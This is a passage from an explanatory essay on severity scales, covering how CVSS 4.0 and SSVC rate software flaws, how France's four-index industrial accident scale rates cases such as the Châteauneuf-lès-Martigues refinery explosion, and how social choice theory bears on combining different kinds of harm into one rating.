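FIRST released CVSS 4.0 on 1 November 2023, according to NVD's *CVSS v4.0 Official Support*. It is the current version in 2026, but 3.1 is still in use. NVD supports versions 2.0, 3.x and 4.0, but no longer makes new assessments under 2.0. A flaw can therefore have several official scores, and a reader has to check which version each score uses.

The new version drops scope and instead rates the three losses twice, once for the flawed system and once for any other systems that an attack reaches through it. It also separates the defences that an attacker must defeat from the conditions that must already hold for the attack to work. With the optional inputs for threats and the local environment, there are about 15 million possible combinations, far too many for people to rank. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains how the committee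 got from there to a score:

1. The committee grouped the 15 million combinations into 270 sets, using rules about which differences matter most. For losses on the flawed system, for example, the highest grade requires a High for both confidentiality and integrity. The middle grade requires at least one High, and the lowest has none.
2. Experts compared combinations that represented the 270 sets and judged which was more severe.
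3. The committee turned these judgements into a ranking with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rate players. Each comparison counted as a match, which the more severe set won.
4. Committee members marked where Low should end and Medium begin, and likewise for the two higher boundaries. The committee has more than 30 members, but only five took part, and it used the average of their answers.
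5. The committee then fitted the sets in each band to the scores available there. Critical, for example, has only the 11 scores from 9.0 to 10.0. Sets with similar Elo points share a score, and the result is a lookup table.
6. A small adjustment, or interpolation, separates flaws within a set. The most severe combination keeps the score from the table, and milder ones move down towards the next set. The committee wanted any change of input to move the score by at least 0.1, but not by more than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking.

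If no other system is affected, version 4.0 scores the three flaws compared above at 8.7 for data theft, 6.9 for minor damage and 9.3 for takeover. The gap between minor damage and data theft grows from 0.2 to 1.8 points, and minor damage drops from "High" to "Medium". Three Lows no longer score close to one High, because a flaw without any High is in the lowest grade however many Lows it has. In this respect version 4.0 is closer than 3.1 to a highest-criterion rule.

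The table addresses much of the 2018 critique. It doesn't need a number like 0.62 for an adjacent network, and its ranking comes from experts' direct comparisons, following steps that FIRST has published. But the table still depends on the opinion of a small group, and there is still no independent record of damage to check it against.

The spacing of the scores is also a problem, because it partly reflects how much experts agree. The committee used gaps in Elo points to decide which sets should share a score, but Elo points predict how often experts will call one set more severe than another, not how much more severe it is. The gap will be wide if every expert agrees that one set is very slightly worse than another, and narrow if experts are split, even if each side thinks the difference is huge.

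Version 4.0 also lets evidence about real attacks lower a score by much more than version 3.1 did. Under 3.1, an analyst could lower a score by only 9% if nobody had shown that an attack worked, so a takeover flaw would go from 9.8 to 9.0 and stay "Critical". Manion had complained that this couldn't separate the few flaws that attackers use from nearly all the others. In version 4.0, if an analyst enters no evidence about attacks, the calculator uses the worst case, so every base score is calculated as if attacks were already under way. FIRST therefore asks publishers to label each score with the inputs behind it. "CVSS-B" stands for a base score alone, and "CVSS-BTE" for one that also includes threats and the environment.

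In both versions, people who publish a score must also publish the vector, a short code that lists every input, such as AV:N for an attack over a network. Heartbleed's vector under version 3.1 ends in C:H/I:N/A:N, which shows that the flaw exposes data and does no other damage. A flaw that only crashes servers also scores 7.5, but its vector ends in C:N/I:N/A:H. Anyone can use the vector to recover the profile, recalculate the score or apply different weights, which an INES level alone doesn't allow. The vector doesn't show why an analyst chose "High" instead of "Low", and people who read only the score don't benefit from it.

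### A decision table in place of a score

Four of the five authors of the 2018 critique also worked on an alternative. Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, set out version 2.0 of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which produces a decision and no score. A security team that has to install a repair answers four questions:

- Are attackers already using the flaw?
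- How exposed is the affected system?
- How useful is the flaw to an attacker?
- How badly would an attack hurt people and the organisation's work?

Each answer is a category, such as "none", "proof of concept" or "active" for the first question. A table, which can also be drawn as a tree, matches every combination of answers to one of four decisions: leave the flaw for now, repair it during regular maintenance, repair it sooner than usual, or drop other work and repair it immediately. Software makers use a different table because they have to decide how soon to write the repair.

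A decision table is also an aggregation rule. Its designers can let one grave answer decide the outcome, as INES does, or let several moderate answers together lead to an urgent repair. They can do the first in one part of the table and the second in another, which no single set of weights allows. Since the table involves no arithmetic, the objection to adding and multiplying ordered categories doesn't apply. An organisation that disagrees with one entry can change only that entry, whereas changing one constant in the version 3.1 equation affects hundreds of scores.

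The lookup table in CVSS 4.0 is similar to this. CERT/CC has rebuilt CVSS 4.0 as a chain of decision tables that give a severity band but no numerical score.

SSVC has drawbacks too. Someone has to fill in and defend every entry in its table. Four questions with three answers each need 81 entries, and eight such questions would need 6,561, so designers have to leave out most of what they know about a flaw. The entries are expert opinion, like the labels behind the CVSS equation. And because there are only four possible decisions, a company with 500 flaws may find 300 of them marked for regular maintenance and need another way to decide which of those to repair first.

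## What is kept when the dimensions stay separate?

INES and CVSS each produce a single number, but France publishes four for an industrial accident, each on a scale from 1 to 6. They cover the dangerous materials released, human and social consequences, environmental consequences, and economic consequences. The European scale of industrial accidents was not meant to keep these dimensions apart.

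The single index of 1994 was the highest level reached on any of 18 criteria, which the scale calls parameters. INES also uses a highest-criterion rule. The French display of 2003 sorts the parameters into four groups and shows the highest level in each. According to *Lessons learnt from industrial accidents* (2015), published by IMPEL, the European network of environmental authorities, the display changed neither the parameters nor the rules for rating them. Readers can still get the 1994 index by taking the highest of the four levels.

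### The 18 parameters

Two parameters measure the dangerous materials: the quantity released and the force of any explosion. Seven concern people: deaths, serious injuries, slight injuries, people left homeless or unable to work, evacuation, loss of services such as water and electricity, and medical supervision lasting three months or more. Five concern the environment: wild animals killed, rare species destroyed, water polluted, ground to clean up, and riverbank or shore to clean up. The last four measure the cost of damage on the site, lost production there, losses outside the site, and cleaning.

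These are the thresholds for seven rows of the table, with at least one from each group:

| Parameter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance released, relative to the upper Seveso threshold | under 0.1% | 0.1–1% | 1–10% | 10–100% | 1–10 times | 10 times or more |
| Deaths, total | – | 1 | 2–5 | 6–19 | 20–49 | 50 or more |
| Deaths among the public | – | – | – | 1 | 2–5 | 6 or more |
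| Loss of water, power or other services, in person-hours | – | under 1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | 10,000–100,000 | 100,000–1 million | 1 million or more |
| Ground or groundwater to clean up, in hectares | 0.1–0.5 | 0.5–2 | 2–10 | 10–50 | 50–200 | 200 or more |
| Damage on the site, in € million | 0.1–0.5 | 0.5–2 | 2–10 | 10–50 | 50–200 | 200 or more |
| Damage and lost production off the site, in € million | – | 0.05–0.1 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.5–2 | 2–10 | 10 or more |

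The scale weights deaths according to who died. One death among the public is level 4, as are two among rescuers from outside the plant or six among its employees. From level 3 upwards, financial losses outside the site reach each level at about a twentieth of the cost of damage inside it. The designers presumably thought that neighbours deserved more protection because they had not chosen to work with the hazard.

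The sums of money are in 1993 values. BARPI's *Lessons learnt from industrial accidents* (2019) still uses the same thresholds, so a rater who forgets to adjust a recent bill for inflation will rate the accident too high.

If an accident releases several substances, raters take the highest of their levels. Two substances that each reach 9% of their thresholds give level 3, although 18% of a single threshold would be level 4. INES instead adds up the isotopes in a release.

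### Why France stopped showing one index

IMPEL's *Lessons learnt from industrial accidents* (2003), the papers from a Dijon seminar for inspectors, explains the change with three accidents that all had an index of 6. The explosion at the AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse killed 30 people and injured more than 5,000. The tanker *Erika* sank with no known human impact, but its oil polluted 300,000 birds, 150 hectares of oyster beds and the coast of five French départements. A fire at the bank Crédit Lyonnais slightly poisoned 56 people and caused losses of almost two billion francs (about €300 million).

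French officials found the single index hard to explain to journalists and victims' associations. They also noted that nobody who saw it would guess that someone had deliberately weighed the different interests against each other when setting the thresholds. On the 1994 scale, for example, €200 million of damage inside a factory has the same level as the deaths of 50 of its employees. People who had lost relatives in the Toulouse accident could reasonably object to seeing a bank fire at the same level.

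The ministry's inspectors discussed a new display in 2002, and a wider group of organisations did so in early 2003. An advisory council on hazardous industrial sites then approved it. Thierry Trouvé, the official in charge of pollution and risk prevention, encouraged the inspectors to try the four indices, but said he would rather have a single indicator for talking to the press after an accident. He cited INES as a kind of model.

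The four indices record the deaths in Toulouse separately from the oil on the coast, but they don't distinguish between amounts above the top threshold. The Toulouse explosion cost 15 billion francs, about twelve times as much as the *Erika* spill at 1.2 billion, but both are level 6 on the economic index.

### A refinery explosion, parameter by parameter

At 5.20 in the morning on 9 November 1992, an explosion shook a refinery at Châteauneuf-lès-Martigues in southern France. Gas had leaked from a pipe 20 centimetres wide and formed a cloud of about five tonnes of butane, propane and light naphtha. The blast destroyed a control room and killed three operators there. A column used to separate propane then exploded, and fires broke out in six places. About 250 firefighters worked until early afternoon to control them.

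The French environment ministry reprinted ARIA's summary of the accident in a 2006 leaflet, Ministère de l'Écologie et du Développement Durable's *Informer la société civile des incidents survenant dans les installations Seveso*. Applying the table to the facts in that summary gives these levels, with 0 for no recorded effect:

| Parameter | Facts | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Substance released | 5 tonnes in the cloud | 3 |
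| Force of explosion | no figure in tonnes of TNT | unknown |
| Deaths | 6 employees | 4 |
| Injuries with at least 24 hours in hospital | between 1 and 9 people | 1 to 3 |
| Slight injuries | at most 8 people | 2 at most |
| Homeless or unable to work | none mentioned | 0 |
| Evacuation | none mentioned | 0 |
| Loss of services | none mentioned | 0 |
| Long medical supervision | none mentioned | 0 |
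| Wild animals | no effect | 0 |
| Rare species | no effect | 0 |
| Water | basins caught the firefighting water | 0 |
| Ground | no effect | 0 |
| Riverbank or shore | no effect | 0 |
| Damage on the site | over 2.5 billion francs, about €380 million | 6 |
| Lost production | closed until 1994, no separate figure | unknown |
| Losses off the site | windows broken up to 8 km away, no figure | unknown |
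| Cleaning | no figure | unknown |

The level for the release assumes the upper Seveso threshold for liquefied petroleum gas, which is 200 tonnes. Five tonnes is 2.5% of that, which gives level 3. This is a minimum, because the later fires burned more fuel. The human index is more certain, because the deaths already put it at 4 and the injuries could not have raised it further.

The economic index depends on how the €380 million is divided. If half was physical damage on the site and half was lost production, the index would be level 5, because raters score each €190 million separately instead of adding them. ARIA describes the whole sum as damage, so level 6 is the better reading. Losses of just €10 million outside the site would also have been enough for level 6.

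The profile is then (3, 4, 0, 6), and the single index of 1994 would have been 6. Financial loss determined that index, although six people had died. The French display shows both facts and also shows that the accident did not harm the environment.

Unknown entries also matter, because a low index can mean either that little happened or that nobody reported the figures. IMPEL warns that missing information can make a rating too low, and blames the companies and public bodies that fail to supply it. In a single index, one well-documented harm can make up for such gaps, as the cost does here, but each of four separate indices needs its own evidence.

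### The case for stopping at four

The indices (3, 4, 0, 6) can be published without anyone deciding how many euros a death is worth. Readers can apply their own priorities to the same figures. Someone who puts human life first will consider the refinery explosion worse than the wreck of the *Erika*, while an oyster farmer in Brittany may think the opposite. An error in one dimension also doesn't affect the others. If the thresholds for money are too low, only the economic indices will be too high.

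The argument is weaker within each group, where the highest level still determines the index. Suppose a city of 250,000 people loses its electricity for four hours. That is a million person-hours, so the human and social index is 6, the same as for an explosion that kills 50 workers. France no longer equates deaths with euros, but it still equates them with person-hours without electricity. A reader can undo this with the 18 levels, but not with the four indices alone.

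The environmental group has a similar problem. For example, a chemical plant in Chalampé leaked cyclohexane, an industrial solvent, in December 2002. By the following August, workers had recovered 480 tonnes from the ground, but the pollution was still 600 metres long and 300 metres wide. That is 18 hectares, which is level 4 for the area of ground needing cleanup.

The volume of polluted water, however, is a calculated figure. At the drinking-water limit of 10 micrograms per litre that IMPEL mentions, 480 tonnes of solvent would give a volume of 48 billion cubic metres. Level 6 starts at 10 million cubic metres, so 100 kilograms would have been enough to reach it. Over 90% of the recovered solvent had been floating in a layer on the groundwater and had never mixed with that much water. The calculated level 6 would still replace the measured level 4 in the environmental index.

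### Accidents that nobody can rank

Without weights, one accident clearly outranks another only if it is at least as high on every index and higher on at least one. The 1974 disaster at Flixborough in England outranks the refinery explosion in this way. A cloud of cyclohexane exploded there with the force of 45 tonnes of TNT, which gives level 4 for materials. Flixborough was worse for people, with 28 employees dead, and the damage to 1,821 homes and 167 businesses is enough for level 6 on the economic index. The refinery explosion scores 0 for the environment, so Flixborough cannot be lower there. Nearly everyone should therefore agree that Flixborough was more severe.

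The refinery explosion and the *Erika* have no such order. One killed six people and left nature unharmed, and the other did the reverse.

A simple calculation suggests how often two accidents can't be ranked. Suppose each of the four indices is equally likely to take any whole-number value from 0 to 6, independently of the others. The chance that one accident scores at least as high as another is 4/7 on a single index and (4/7)⁴, or about 11%, on all four. Since either accident could be the worse one, about 21% of pairs can be ranked, after correcting for ties, and the other 79% can't. Real accidents are probably easier to rank, because a big explosion tends to score high on several indices at once.

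The same calculation also supports grouping the parameters. People could rank 63% of pairs with two indices, but fewer than one in 10,000 with all 18 parameters kept separate. Four indices are a compromise between hiding differences and making comparison nearly impossible, although the calculation can't show that four is the best number.

### How users rebuild a single cut-off

Officials and researchers often need a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to notify the European Commission of an accident or whether to include it in a study. Four separate indices don't give them one, so they have to combine the indices again.

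The French ministry went back to a single number for early announcements. From December 2006, chemical and oil industry associations encouraged companies to publish the index for dangerous materials soon after an incident, with an account of what had happened. Companies can estimate the quantity released long before anyone has added up the damage. But the ministry warns in its leaflet that this index doesn't represent the severity of the consequences, which also depend on who was exposed and how well the emergency measures worked. At Châteauneuf-lès-Martigues the index would have been about 3. In Toulouse, where BARPI's *Explosion in the AZF fertilizer plant* (2013) puts the force at 20 to 40 tonnes of TNT, the explosion parameter alone gives 4. Residents who heard only these numbers could not have known that the first accident killed six people and the second killed 30.

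Researchers have used the scale as a filter. *Technological risk*, a chapter by Wood, Allford and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports preliminary results on chemical accidents around the world between 2012 and 2016. It counts 29 national or regional disasters and 21 "local shocks", which were accidents whose effects, according to newspapers, corresponded to at least level 3 on the European scale. The chapter cites the 1994 scale and doesn't specify one of the French indices, so level 3 on any parameter was probably enough. An accident would then qualify if it killed two workers, caused €2 million of damage inside a factory, or left 400 people without water for two and a half hours. This is a reasonable way to find accidents to study, but a poor basis for claiming that all 21 were about equally serious.

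French officials can use a different cut-off for each parameter when deciding which events count as major accidents. BARPI's method marks the qualifying entries in the table, and an event has to meet only one of the listed criteria. Officials therefore don't have to assume that a 3 for deaths is as serious as a 3 for money. The "major accident" label applies only to events at Seveso sites that involve a dangerous substance.

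The 18 parameters were not enough for this purpose, so BARPI adds criteria for long-term damage to half a hectare of protected habitat or one hectare of a lake, and for damage across a national border. It also lets experts decide whether cases such as smoke or bad smells that bother residents for about two hours are ordinary accidents or incidents. The result is again a highest-criterion rule, but it has two possible outcomes instead of six levels and leaves some room for judgement.

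The European Commission's *Review of the monitoring system under the Seveso-III-Directive* (2018) instead reused a ranking that the JRC had developed from the European scale for a 2013 study of 99 refinery accidents caused by corrosion. The JRC kept the kinds of harm separate but reduced the six levels to five categories. For material and environmental damage, the categories run from "none" to "very high", and each covers costs ten times as large as the one before. "Very high" means anything above €1 million.

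This ranking brings back an exchange rate, because it measures environmental damage in euros. It also gives the same label to costs that the European scale rates differently. On that scale, €1 million is level 2 for damage inside the site and level 4 for cleanup. The top category is very broad. It includes nearly 60% of the refinery accidents with reported material damage, and it would cover both the €380 million explosion at Châteauneuf-lès-Martigues and a fire that cost €1.1 million.

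Poor data limit any such ranking. Of 258 accident reports from general chemical manufacturers in the EU's database, only 66 gave any costs. The review also found that France appeared to be the only member state with a database presenting the social and economic effects of accidents. A researcher comparing accidents across Europe therefore has to rate most of those outside France from whatever the reports mention, rather than simply collecting four indices for each country.

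## Can harms of different kinds be placed on one scale?

Anyone who merges France's four indices back into one number has to decide how a level on one index compares with a level on another. Suppose officials rate accidents for deaths, pollution and cost. An explosion scores 4 for deaths and 1 for each of the others, while a spill scores 3 for all three. If officials add the levels, the spill is worse, with a total of 9 against 6. But if each level means ten times as much harm as the one below, so that level 1 stands for 10 units of harm and level 4 for 10,000, the explosion is worse, with 10,020 units against 3,000.

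Which accident ranks as worse depends on how much more harm each level represents than the one below. If each level meant only twice as much harm, the totals would be 20 and 24, and the spill would again be worse. The two accidents tie when the factor is about 2.7. On the European scale of industrial accidents, each threshold for deaths is between 2 and 3.3 times the one before. If harm on every dimension rose at a similar rate, either accident could rank as worse.

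### What a level number can support

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how far their numbers can be changed without changing the information. An ordinal scale gives only the order, so levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 could just as well be numbered 1, 2, 3 and 50. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps also mean equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as weight in kilograms, has a true zero, so only the unit can be changed. "Ten times as much" therefore makes sense for kilograms but not for ordinal levels.

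A claim based on a scale should therefore stay true under every allowed change of the numbers. If the levels are ordinal, "the spill has the higher total" fails this test, because scoring level 4 as 50 gives the explosion 52 points and leaves the spill with 9. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, a note on rating scales, quotes a description of such claims as "just artifacts of the particular version of the scale".

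The highest-criterion rule passes the test if people relabel all dimensions in the same way, because the explosion's highest level stays above the spill's. It fails if they relabel only one dimension. For example, if the third level of pollution became level 5, the spill would be (3, 5, 3) and would outrank the explosion. The rule therefore doesn't depend on the size of the steps between levels, but it does require each level to represent comparable severity in every dimension.

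The highest-criterion rule can conflict with a sum because each level covers a range of harm. A harm just inside level 4 is 10,000 units, while three harms near the top of level 3 can add up to almost 30,000. Suppose instead that all harms at a given level were the same size, and ten times the size of those one level below. Then, with fewer than ten dimensions, lower-level harms could not add up to one at level 4, and the rule's only error would be to treat some unequal accidents as ties.

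### Why rankings alone are not enough

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 how a group could combine its members' rankings of some options into one ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that researchers have applied the same mathematics to decisions with several criteria. For a severity scale, the harm dimensions correspond to the group's members and the accidents to the options. Each dimension supplies only a ranking of the accidents from worst to mildest.

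| Accident | Deaths | Polluted ground, in hectares | Cost, in € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant fire | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Train derailment | 2 | 60 | 1 |
| Tank collapse | 0 | 8 | 90 |

One rule is to rank one accident above another if it is worse on most dimensions. The fire then ranks above the derailment, being worse on deaths and cost, and the derailment ranks above the tank collapse, being worse on deaths and pollution. But the tank collapse ranks above the fire, being worse on pollution and cost, so the rule can't put the three accidents in order.

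Arrow looked for a rule that would meet five conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If one event is worse than another on every dimension, it is worse overall.
- The overall order of two events depends only on how the dimensions order those two.
- No dimension dictates, meaning that no single dimension settles the overall order whenever two events differ on it.

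He proved that no rule can meet all five conditions when there are at least three events to rank. If a rule meets the four conditions other than the ban on a dictating dimension, then one dimension alone decides the order of any two events that differ on it. If that dimension is deaths, an accident that kills one person ranks as more severe than any accident that kills no one, however much pollution the other accident causes.

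If deaths and pollution are the only dimensions, the rule can use only the fact that the fire killed more people than the derailment but polluted less ground. The rankings don't record how many more people died, and the fourth condition rules out looking at other accidents. The same is true of every other pair in which one accident killed more people and the other polluted more ground, so the rule has no basis for favoring deaths in one pair and pollution in another. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove this step from the fourth condition and a stronger version of the third.

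The rule can't treat all these conflicts as ties. Suppose accident A is worse than B on both dimensions, while C has fewer deaths than either but more pollution. C would tie with both A and B, so A and B would have to tie with each other, even though A is worse on both dimensions. The rule must therefore let the same dimension, either deaths or pollution, decide every conflict.

Without the fourth condition, which may look like the easiest one to give up, an unrelated accident can change how two others compare. The Borda count, an old voting method that doesn't meet this condition, awards points for each place in a ranking. If the fire and the derailment are the only accidents, the fire gets 2 points and the derailment 1. Adding the tank collapse gives all three accidents 3 points, so the derailment becomes as severe as the fire, which would be absurd on a public scale.

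The philosopher Susan Hurley has objected to the first condition. Unlike a voter, who can change their mind, a moral criterion ranks any given options in only one way, so she sees no reason to demand a rule for every possible combination. Her objection is fair for a fixed list of past accidents, but people write a severity scale before the accidents happen, so it has to work for any profile that occurs. Other economists have also proved versions of the theorem for fixed rankings. These versions replace the fourth condition with a requirement that a rule order any two pairs of events the same way if each dimension orders both pairs the same way.

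Arrow's remaining assumption, which most severity scales drop, is that the rule can use only rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, this assumption is easier to justify for voting than for judging how good outcomes are.

### What calibration adds

Severity levels work like school grades. Two accidents can both be "serious" for deaths, and a third can be "serious" for cost. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when an odd number of voters give grades, ranking the candidates by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions. The highest-criterion rule also meets them.

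But the grades have to mean the same thing from every voter. If voters' thresholds for "good" can differ widely, their grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies again. The same problem would arise on a severity scale if one committee set the levels for deaths, another set the levels for cost, and nobody checked that their level 3s were equally severe. The designers of INES made this kind of comparison when they capped near misses at Level 3.

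With calibrated levels, economists have worked out which rules remain. Their theorems are about people's welfare, but d'Aspremont and Gevers (2001), in *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability*, point out that the same framework can serve for decisions with several objectives. For accidents, a harm dimension replaces each person, and the dimension with the highest level replaces the worst-off person. In these terms, the conditions that Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, discusses are as follows:

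- The rule gives a complete ranking for every possible combination of levels.
- The order of two events depends only on their own levels.
- An event with a higher level on every dimension is worse.
- Relabelling the levels on all dimensions in the same increasing way changes nothing.
- Swapping the names of the dimensions changes nothing.

Under these conditions, the rule has to sort each event's levels from highest to lowest and compare events by the level at one fixed position, such as the highest, second-highest, median or lowest. Roberts credits this result to Louis Gevers in 1979. If graver harms must also count at least as much as milder ones, the rule has to use the highest level. The conditions don't determine the order of events that tie at the chosen position.

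This is the best mathematical support for the highest-criterion rule, but it assumes that the calibration is right. Swapping the levels for deaths and cost is justified only if a 4 for deaths is as severe as a 4 for cost. The rule is also sensitive to calibration errors. If the levels for cost are all one too high, every accident whose severity is set by cost is rated one level too high, while an average of four dimensions would rise by a quarter of a level.

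D'Aspremont and Gevers settled the ties in 1977 by adding three conditions to independence, the common relabelling and the swapping of names. An event that is at least as bad as another on every dimension and worse on one must rank as worse. A dimension on which two events are equal must not affect their order. The rule must not start by comparing the lowest levels. The only rule that meets all six conditions is the one economists call leximin, which compares the highest levels first, then the second-highest if those are equal, and so on.

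The highest-criterion rule breaks two of these conditions. It treats (5, 4, 4) and (5, 0, 0) as equal, although the first is worse on two dimensions and equal on the third. It also ranks (4, 2) above (3, 2) but treats (4, 5) and (3, 5) as equal, so the result depends on a dimension where the two events have the same score. If INES used leximin, a core melt that also killed three workers could rank above one that killed nobody. Officials would then have to publish more than one number, such as "5, then 4".

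Leximin still has the other weakness of the highest-criterion rule, which is that no number of 3s can outweigh a 4. Economists make the same complaint about leximin when it is applied to welfare, where the smallest gain for the worst-off person outweighs any losses to everyone else.

The theorems also exclude methods based on a fixed standard, such as ranking accidents by how many dimensions reach "serious". The common relabelling rules these out because it preserves only the order of the levels, not what "serious" means. Written severity levels do have fixed meanings, so a regulator could still rank accidents by this count without measuring the steps between levels. However, the count treats every dimension that reaches the threshold as equally important.

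### What a sum needs

Adding up harms requires people to compare differences. The explosion, at (4, 1, 1), is one level above the spill on deaths and two levels below it on both pollution and cost. To combine these differences, someone has to know how much harm each step represents in a common unit. The dimensions don't need a common zero, because adding a constant to every pollution score raises both totals equally.

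If differences can be compared in this way but levels cannot, Arrow's other conditions imply that the rule must be a weighted sum, except in how it treats ties. If swapping the dimensions' names must not change the result, the weights must also be equal. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved the equal-weights version in 1977.

Ranking the differences isn't enough to decide which event is worse. Suppose experts agree that the explosion's extra step on deaths adds more harm than either the spill's extra pollution or its extra cost. They still can't tell from that ranking alone whether it outweighs the two together. Roberts proves that if a rule may use only the order of such differences between the two events, a weighted sum works only when it gives two dimensions equal weight and ignores all the others.

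The experts can get around this problem by expressing one kind of harm in steps of another. If they judge that raising cost from 1 to 3 is as bad as raising pollution from 3 to 4, they can replace the spill's extra cost with one more step of pollution. That leaves only one comparison, between one step on deaths and three steps on pollution.

Better measurement within each dimension doesn't stop one dimension from dictating the result. This holds even if people can compare one difference in deaths with another, and one difference in pollution with another, as long as they can't compare deaths with pollution. The fourth condition lets the rule use only two values on each dimension, and comparing differences within a dimension takes at least three.

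Harms measured on scales with a true zero can also be multiplied together. Deaths times hectares polluted gives the same ranking as deaths times square metres polluted, so no exchange rate between deaths and area is needed. But a fire that kills 50 people and pollutes no land would score zero.

| Rule | Comparison it relies on | Changes that leave the ranking intact |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension dictates | Order within each dimension | A different increasing relabelling of each dimension |
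| Highest level, or leximin | Levels across dimensions | The same increasing relabelling of all dimensions |
| Weighted sum | Differences across dimensions | Adding a constant to any dimension, or multiplying all by one number |
| Product | A true zero on each dimension | Multiplying each dimension by its own positive number |

### Three sources of weights

The constants in CVSS came from a committee's judgement of software flaws. In other fields, people have tried to measure weights more directly.

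Economists put a money value on reductions in the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay €50 to lower their risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay €5 million to prevent one death on average. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines recommend a central value of $7.4 million in 2006 prices, adjusted for later years. The main objection is that poor people can't pay as much as rich people, so this method gives their lives a lower value. Agencies usually avoid this within a country by using one value for everyone, but that is an ethical decision that doesn't follow from what people would pay.

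Money values can also be used to check a scale's calibration. Going by the lowest figures for each level on the European scale, one death equals €500,000 of on-site damage at level 2 but €4 million at level 6, so no single exchange rate fits the table. Adding up deaths and damage would therefore require the original figures.

Health statisticians combine illness and early death in one measure by using disability weights, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. They multiply a condition's weight by the years people live with it, then add the years lost through early death. In the Global Burden of Disease study for 2010, the weight for blindness was 0.195, down from about 0.6 in earlier editions. The 2010 weight was based on surveys that asked people which of two people described to them was healthier. Critics object that the weights treat a year of a disabled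 person's life as worth less than a year of anyone else's. Defenders reply that the weights measure loss of health, not a person's worth. The weights also depend heavily on how researchers define a condition and what they ask, as the drop for blindness shows, and this is a problem for anyone who wants to use them to compare different kinds of harm.

Structured expert comparison can cover harms that have neither a price nor a medical definition. In 2010 David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips published a ranking of 20 drugs on 16 criteria, from deaths to crime and damage to family life. A group of experts scored the drugs from 0 to 100 on each criterion. They then judged how much a rise from 0 to 100 on one criterion mattered compared with the same rise on another. Adding the scores requires this comparison of differences. Alcohol scored highest overall, at 72, ahead of heroin at 55.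 The main objection is that expertise in drugs doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much crime should count relative to death, so another group with different values could produce a different ranking.

Merging the experts' weights raises Arrow's problem again. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, studied how to combine people's conflicting comparisons into one set. Under mild conditions, if the comparisons cover only levels and differences, one person's comparisons have to prevail. If they are on a ratio scale, a weighted geometric average works. This is a reason to ask experts how many times as bad one harm is as another. If one expert says that a death is as bad as 10 polluted hectares and another says 1,000, the geometric average with equal weights is 100.

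### Harms that may have no exchange rate

Some philosophers deny that a single number can represent how bad different kinds of harm are. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), argued that two options can be unequal even though neither is better. His test is to improve one of them slightly. For example, someone might compare the fatal refinery explosion at Châteauneuf-lès-Martigues with the *Erika* oil spill and judge neither to be worse. If the two were equal, one more slight injury at the refinery would make the explosion worse than the spill. But this person would probably still judge neither to be worse, which would mean they never considered the two equal. A weighted sum can't represent that judgement, because two totals are either equal or one is higher.

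Raz's argument also counts against the highest-criterion rule, which needs no weights but still has to match levels across dimensions. Someone who accepts the argument for deaths and pollution should publish both levels without combining them into one.

Economists usually reply that decisions imply trade-offs anyway. A government that spends €10 million on blast walls instead of cleaner rivers has put saving some lives ahead of preventing some pollution, whether or not it states an exchange rate between them. Refusing to state one can also be wasteful. Suppose a shipping office could keep ten more hectares clean by accepting one more death, while a chemicals office could prevent one death for every extra hectare polluted. If the shipping office does this and the chemicals office prevents two deaths by polluting two more hectares, one more person lives and eight more hectares stay clean overall.

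Raz's defenders can answer that a choice shows only what an agency did, and that people often choose between things they can't rank. That is true of a single decision, but the waste remains when an agency makes hundreds of them. The economists' reply is therefore strong when a score is used to divide a budget or order a list of repairs. It is much weaker when a score is used to announce how severe an accident was, because nobody has to choose between the *Erika* and the refinery.

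A middle position allows a range of rates instead of one exact rate or none. Amartya Sen, another economist, pointed out that we can be sure Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we can't compare their feelings exactly. He proposed ranking two outcomes only if every acceptable set of weights puts them in the same order. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, likewise finds that even very weak assumptions about comparability can narrow the options considerably.

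People might agree only that a death in an accident is as bad as somewhere between 5 and 100 polluted hectares. They could still rank an accident with six deaths and no pollution as worse than one with a single death and 20 polluted hectares, because the five extra deaths are as bad as at least 25 polluted hectares. If the second accident had polluted 50 hectares, they could not rank the two, because the order would depend on whether a death is worse than 10 polluted hectares.

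## How much information is lost at each step?

Even if everyone agreed on how many polluted hectares are as bad as one death, a severity level would contain much less information than the facts behind it. Raters lose detail when they sort measurements into bands and again when they combine the dimensions. In CVSS, they lose more when they convert the numeric score into a word such as "High".

### Sorting measurements into bands

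The IAEA designed INES levels to rise in roughly tenfold steps, so releases of 5,100 and 49,000 terabecquerels are both Level 6, although the second is almost ten times the first.

Two releases in the band from 5,000 to 50,000 terabecquerels can differ by up to a factor of ten. They typically differ by a factor of about two if releases between 5,000 and 16,000 are about as common as those between 16,000 and 50,000. The top band loses more information because it has no upper limit. If INES continued in tenfold steps, the release of 5.4 million terabecquerels in the IAEA's Chernobyl-like example would be Level 9.

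Bands of equal width lose more detail among small harms. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) compares several ways of dividing a range from 0 to 100. With five equal bands, 0.5 and 19 both fall in the lowest band, although 19 is 38 times as large. With tenfold bands, they are two levels apart.

Krisper also points out that banding discards uncertainty. One team may know the size of a release to within 5%, while another can only narrow it to three levels. Both have to report a single level, so readers can't tell which estimate is less certain.

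### Combining four indices

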